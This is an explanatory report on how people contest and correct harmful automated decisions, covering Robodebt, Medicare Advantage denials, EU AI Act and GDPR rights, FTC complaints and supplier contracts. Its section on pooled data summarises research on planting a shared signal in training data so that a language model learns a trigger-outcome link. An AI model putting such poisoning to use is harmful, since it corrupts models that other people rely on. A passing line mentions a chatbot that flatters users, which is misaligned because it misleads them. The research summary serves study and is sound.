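An organisation can have good evidence that its system is harming people and still fail to correct it. The Dutch National Ombudsman recommended compensation for parents in 2017, but such recommendations have no legal force, and the tax administration did not pay.

An institution can compel a correction if it is independent of the provider and the deployer and can order one of them to reverse a decision, change a system or stop using it. Courts can do this, as can some regulators and appeal bodies.

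Institutions that can compel a correction can order relief, repair or both. Relief corrects the harm to one person, for example by restoring a stopped payment. Repair changes the system so that it stops making the same mistake. An Australian tribunal gave relief to people with Robodebt debts while the department went on averaging other people's income. Repair can also come without relief. Michigan stopped its purely automated fraud findings in 2015, but many people it had already accused waited years for their money.

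### What a person needs to contest a decision

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it ends the welfare payments they live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. Courts still use the test set in *Mathews*, weighing what the person could lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. Proof that software makes many mistakes therefore strengthens the case for a hearing, though claimants seldom have such proof when they first sue.

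People can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, so review starts with a notice that gives usable reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. Developers often explain a model's output with a counterfactual, such as "you would have got the loan if you earned €300 more a month". This helps someone who plans to apply again, but not someone who suspects that the lender used an unlawful rule. A Robodebt letter could truthfully have said that the debt would disappear if the person's average income were lower, without explaining why averaging was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) argues that people need any evidence that helps them understand how the decision was made, and questions whether an organisation that can't support a challenge should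 automate the decision at all.

People also need support while they wait for a hearing. Medicaid, the US public health cover for people on low incomes, normally continues existing benefits if the person asks for a hearing before a cut takes effect. Suppose 1,000 claimants each appeal against losing £100 a week, hearings take 30 weeks, and 600 of them win. If payments stop during the appeal, those 600 go without a total of £1.8 million, and the agency loses nothing by being slow. If payments continue and the agency later recovers half of what it paid the other 400, it loses £600,000 and has a reason to hurry. But people who lose end up in debt, which may discourage some with good cases from appealing.

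Finally, the person reviewing the case needs the time, information and authority to disagree with the software. Michigan's agency often made wrong fraud findings even when its staff had played some part in them.

### Automatic outside review in US health insurance

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer whether or not the patient asks. That review is not automatic in Medicaid managed care, where private insurers run Medicaid for the states, or in the Affordable Care Act (ACA) marketplace, where people buy their own cover. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that in 2025 insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care and 43 per cent in the ACA marketplace.

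These figures cover only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, and KFF weighted each insurer by its membership, not by its number of appeals. The first figure is therefore not evidence of a fall from the 80.7 per cent that KFF reported for 2024.

The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers are more careful when they review denials at the first appeal if they know that an outsider will see the ones they uphold. Suppose an insurer knows that it should cover a $10,000 treatment, and that an outside reviewer would order it to pay in 90 per cent of such cases. Upholding the denial saves the insurer an average of $1,000 if every such case goes to the reviewer, but $9,820 if only 2 per cent do. The 2 per cent figure comes from KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*, which gives it as the share of upheld Medicaid denials that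 reached a state hearing in 2019. Some states also offered an outside medical review on request, but patients or their doctors used it for only 5 per cent of upheld denials, according to Healthcare Dive.

Centene sells all three kinds of cover, and its results fit the explanation. It overturned more than 90 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 54 per cent in the ACA marketplace and at most 48 per cent in Medicaid. But UnitedHealth overturned 81 per cent in Medicaid with no automatic review, so a high rate can have other causes. The three programmes also serve different patients who need different treatments, and a high overturn rate may only mean that the first decisions were worse or that patients appealed only strong cases.

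Part of the gap could also come from how reversals are counted, since insurers are supposed to include those by outside reviewers in the 2025 figures. But that can't explain all of it, because in 2019 patients won about a third of first appeals to the insurer in Medicaid and far more in Medicare Advantage. A fair test would introduce automatic review in some states before others and compare the results. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) recommended requiring automatic review in every state, but the federal agency in charge did not say whether it agreed.

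Automatic review is fairly cheap because it starts only after a failed appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers upheld about 91,000 denials on appeal in 2024, so at $500 a case, outside review would cost about $45 million. Reviewing all 4.1 million denials would cost about $2 billion. However, limiting review to failed appeals would not help the patients in the 3.6 million cases where nobody appealed the denial.

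The inspector general has sampled denials without waiting for appeals. In a 2022 report, its physicians found that 13 per cent of the denied Medicare Advantage requests they examined met Medicare's coverage rules. The appeal figures for 2024 were consistent with a rate anywhere from 9 to 98 per cent, so the sample suggests that the true rate is near the bottom of that range. If the rate has not changed since the inspectors drew their sample in 2019, 13 per cent of 4.1 million denials is still about 530,000 a year.

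None of these figures separates out the decisions in which insurers used AI. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using AI.

### What courts can order

A court can order an agency to reveal how its software works, and one ruling can bind the agency in every similar case. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in 2012 and obtained the formula through the court. The ACLU's experts found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as unreliable and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 the judge ruled that the method violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and in 2017 the state agreed to develop a new one.

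Class actions make such lawsuits affordable. Someone who has lost $400 can't spend $300,000 on a lawyer, but 10,000 people who have each lost $400 have $4 million at stake between them. Automation can help them qualify as a class, because software that applies one rule to everybody raises the same legal question in every case. A common question is harder to show when hundreds of officials each used their own judgment.

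The main drawback is time. Idaho's case took five years to settle, and three years after families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, no court has ruled on their main allegations. An organisation that is often in court can also influence which cases reach judgment. The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that it can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. The people who settle get their money, but their cases set no precedent for later claimants. Robodebt's administrators did something similar when they reduced Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero before a judge could rule.

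### Rights under European law

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation and lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises a system. But the authority only has to take the complaint "into account", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using high-risk AI systems, such as decisions about who receives public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not entitle the person to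 have the decision changed.

Legislators postponed much of this in July 2026, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Collective lawsuits by consumer organisations | 27 July 2026 |
| Right to complain | 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Deployers' duty to tell people about a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 |
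| High-risk rules for public authorities' older systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The right to an explanation has two dates because the rules that define high-risk systems were postponed but Article 86 was not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right will have little practical reach until those rules apply. A benefits model already in use by then does not have to comply with the new rules until 2030 unless its design changes significantly. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote by hand, so it would probably never cover a scheme like Robodebt. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the provision for new collective lawsuits as already in force, but these lawsuits are for consumers' disputes with businesses and are unlikely to help against a benefits agency.

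The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. These include assistants whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI within the largest online platforms. The office can enter premises, order a company to comply and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. It must publish its decisions, which, unlike private settlements, could help later complainants. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, members of the public can now complain online but must give their names. They must also identify a breach of the Act, which would be difficult for a user whose complaint is that a chatbot flatters people.

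The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whether or not software counts as AI. Article 22 restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. Where it allows them, it generally guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the result. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but for several drivers the court was not persuaded that this review was more than symbolic.

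In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had relied on a credit score from SCHUFA, a German agency, to refuse a loan. Each company could deflect a challenge by pointing to the other's role in the refusal. As Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21*, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The ruling lets a person challenge the provider when the deployer mostly follows the provider's output.

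Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that in February 2025 the same court ruled that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a formula is not enough. If the organisation claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the person may see.

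Anyone whose data an organisation has misused can complain to a data protection authority. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and report the outcome, and the person can sue the authority if it doesn't. In 2024, the EU Court of Justice held that an authority does not have to order a correction every time it finds a breach.

These rights may change. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22, although EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among national governments appeared to drop the idea. The Commission also wanted to let organisations refuse requests for personal data if they had reasonable grounds to think the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler* notes that this would ease the organisation's burden of proof, in contrast to a March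 2026 ruling by the Court of Justice. An agency might try to use such a rule to refuse claimants who want their file for an appeal. National governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to agree its own in February.

### Regulators and attorneys general in the United States

The FTC can act against a business on behalf of people who had no say in its choice of software. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged customers thousands of times. A December 2023 order bars the company from using the technology for security or surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the images and any models it built from them. Shoppers could not cancel the system, and many did not know it was there. But Rite Aid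 had switched it off in 2020, while Reuters was investigating, so the order came too late to end the harm.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible breaches of consumer protection law. The same month, according to Tech Policy Press, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. A subpoena only forces a company to hand over evidence, but the lawsuits could end in orders that change the product. Anyone may complain to the FTC or an attorney general, but neither has to act on the complaint.

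In 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test and monitor such systems and, where appropriate, offer people human review and an appeal. They must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements unless their own chief AI officer grants a waiver, so agencies largely oversee their own compliance. The memorandum does not cover state agencies, which run Medicaid and unemployment insurance.

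### Contracts and complaints against suppliers

An agency can correct its supplier's software faster than a court can, if the contract allows it. Useful terms let the agency suspend the software without penalty, let outsiders test it, and require the supplier to fix faults by a deadline at its own expense. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, strong independent audit rights eliminated the harm however costly it was to switch suppliers.

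Suppose repairing a fault would cost a supplier $500,000, and the agency pays the same fee either way. The contract gives the supplier no reason to make the repair. If the contract instead lets the agency withhold $100 for each payment the software wrongly stops, and a random sample suggests 10,000 such errors a year, the supplier could lose $1 million a year by leaving the fault alone. But suppliers will charge more for such a contract, and an agency that saves money whenever a payment stops has little reason to ask for one. Claimants normally can't enforce the contract themselves.

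A supplier can spread a fault from one customer to another. The consultancy Deloitte provides Medicaid eligibility software to Texas and at least 20 other states, according to EPIC (2024), a privacy group. In January 2024 EPIC and two other advocacy groups, the National Health Law Program and Upturn, asked the FTC to investigate the Texas system. They alleged that it did not reliably use records the state already held to check who still qualified, and that errors had harmed hundreds of thousands of people. The National Health Law Program's *FTC Complaint Requests Investigation into Deloitte’s Texas Medicaid Eligibility System* explains that the groups wanted the FTC to pause the system, publish details of its programming and require a plan to reduce the risks. Deloitte defended its technology in Axios' *Software errors forced many to lose Medicaid, complaint to FTC alleges* (2024). The article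 also reports that Texas had removed 61 per cent of the people it reviewed, the highest rate in the country, though a strict state policy could produce a high rate even if the software worked properly.

Stronger evidence came from Tennessee, where babies had lost cover because Deloitte's software did not link them to their mothers, according to the San Antonio Current's *Federal complaint faults Texas Medicaid software glitches for removal errors*. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Tennessee had unlawfully ended thousands of people's cover, as TDMR's *Judge Rules Thousands Illegally Booted off Tennessee Medicaid by Deloitte System* describes. The judge wrote that getting Medicaid should not require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". The ruling bound the state but not Deloitte or its other customers.

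An FTC order against Deloitte could have affected every state that used its software. The groups sent the FTC more evidence that October, but the National Health Law Program's *FTC Complaint* (2024) page lists no decision. The FTC usually investigates in private and does not have to respond to complainants.

In the EU, a company that builds a product on another provider's general-purpose AI model can complain to the European Commission if that provider breaks its duties, for instance by withholding technical documentation. The Commission has a separate channel for these complaints (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). PPC Land points out that the provider can gain access to the complaint file, which may deter a company that depends on the model from complaining.

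### Lawyers, unions and pooled data

Most of these routes are hard to use without help. Two randomised trials differ on how much a lawyer helps in an individual case. In New York's housing court, Carroll Seron and colleagues (2001) found that 22 per cent of tenants with a lawyer had judgments against them, compared with 51 per cent of those without one. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak (2012) found no clear effect when a Harvard student clinic offered help with unemployment benefit appeals. Most claimants in that study won anyway, and many of those who got no offer found help elsewhere. Neither trial measured the kind of work Legal Aid did in Arkansas, where it connected separate cases and got the algorithm stopped.

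Unions can also compel corrections on behalf of employees. Houston's school district used software to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and relied on the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The supplier kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their own scores. Their union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge let the due process claim go forward. That October the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The settlement set no precedent, so other school districts could keep using such scores to dismiss teachers.

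People can also try to change a model directly, by coordinating the data they give it. Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In their basic strategy, every member of a group adds the same unusual signal to their data and pairs it with the outcome the group wants. The model learns to associate the two, so anyone who later uses the signal is likely to get that outcome. If the model fits its data perfectly, the chance of success is at least

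1 − ((1 − α) / α) × Δ × ξ

Here α is the group's share of the training data, and ξ is the share of other people's data that happens to contain the signal. Δ, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that other data favours a different outcome. If a group supplies 1 per cent of the data and its signal appears in one in 100,000 other records, the chance is at least 1 − 99 × 0.00001, or 99.9 per cent. If the signal appears in one in 100 other records, the guaranteed chance can be as low as 1 per cent.

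Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing site, training a language model more than 2,000 times to predict people's skills. Groups that supplied well under 1 per cent of the CVs could strongly influence the model's predictions. The groups were simulated, and no company was trying to remove their signal. The strategy also requires members to control both the signal and the outcome recorded in the training data. Benefit claimants do not decide whether an agency labels their claims correct, and altering their data could amount to fraud. A group with bad intentions could use the same method.

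### Cost, delay and capture

The strongest practical objection to review is that it takes staff and slows down a service that most people use without trouble. If an agency makes a million decisions a year and someone spends 20 minutes checking each, it needs about 200 full-time reviewers. If 12 per cent of decisions are refusals, checking only those would take about 24. Approvals could then stay as fast as before, but some people with valid claims would wait longer for a correct decision.

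Stopping a faulty system can also do more harm than leaving it in place. If software wrongly refuses 5 per cent of 100,000 valid claims and the staff who replace it wrongly refuse 8 per cent, stopping the software causes 3,000 more wrongful refusals. A court that hears only from people the software harmed may never learn how the staff's error rate compares. A court can reduce this risk by setting a deadline for repair, or by suspending only the software's refusals while its approvals continue.

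The institutions that hold these powers have their own interests. Regulators deal every week with the companies they supervise and may hire from them, which can lead them to share the companies' view of what is reasonable. They are also exposed to politics. Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* was addressed to five commissioners in October 2024. By the end of March 2025, the chair had left and President Trump had dismissed two other commissioners. Most state attorneys general are elected, and they have more to gain from suing a famous AI company than from pursuing errors in benefits software. They also usually defend their own state's agencies in court, so people harmed by a state benefits system can rarely count on them.

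The speeds in this table are rough, and the entries describe what each channel usually does.

| Channel | Who can start it | What it reveals | Whom it binds | Speed | Does it repair the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | The person affected | Reasons in one case | Deployer, for that person | Days to months | Rarely |
| Automatic outside review | Starts by itself after a failed appeal | Errors in upheld denials | Insurer, for that patient | Days to weeks | Indirectly, if it makes insurers more careful |
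| Class action | A few people with a lawyer | Internal documents and sometimes the method | The organisation sued, for the whole class | Years | Sometimes |
| Data protection complaint in the EU | The person whose data it is | How the organisation used their data | Provider or deployer | Months to years | If the authority orders it |
| AI Act complaint | Anyone | Whatever the authority investigates | Provider or deployer | Too new to tell | If the authority orders it |
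| FTC or attorney general | The authority, with or without complaints | Internal records | The company | Years | Often, if it wins or settles |
| Contract terms | Deployer | Test and audit results | Provider | Weeks to months | Yes, if the deployer insists |
| Pooled data | Enough participants | Little | Nobody | At the next retraining | It changes the model, for better or worse |
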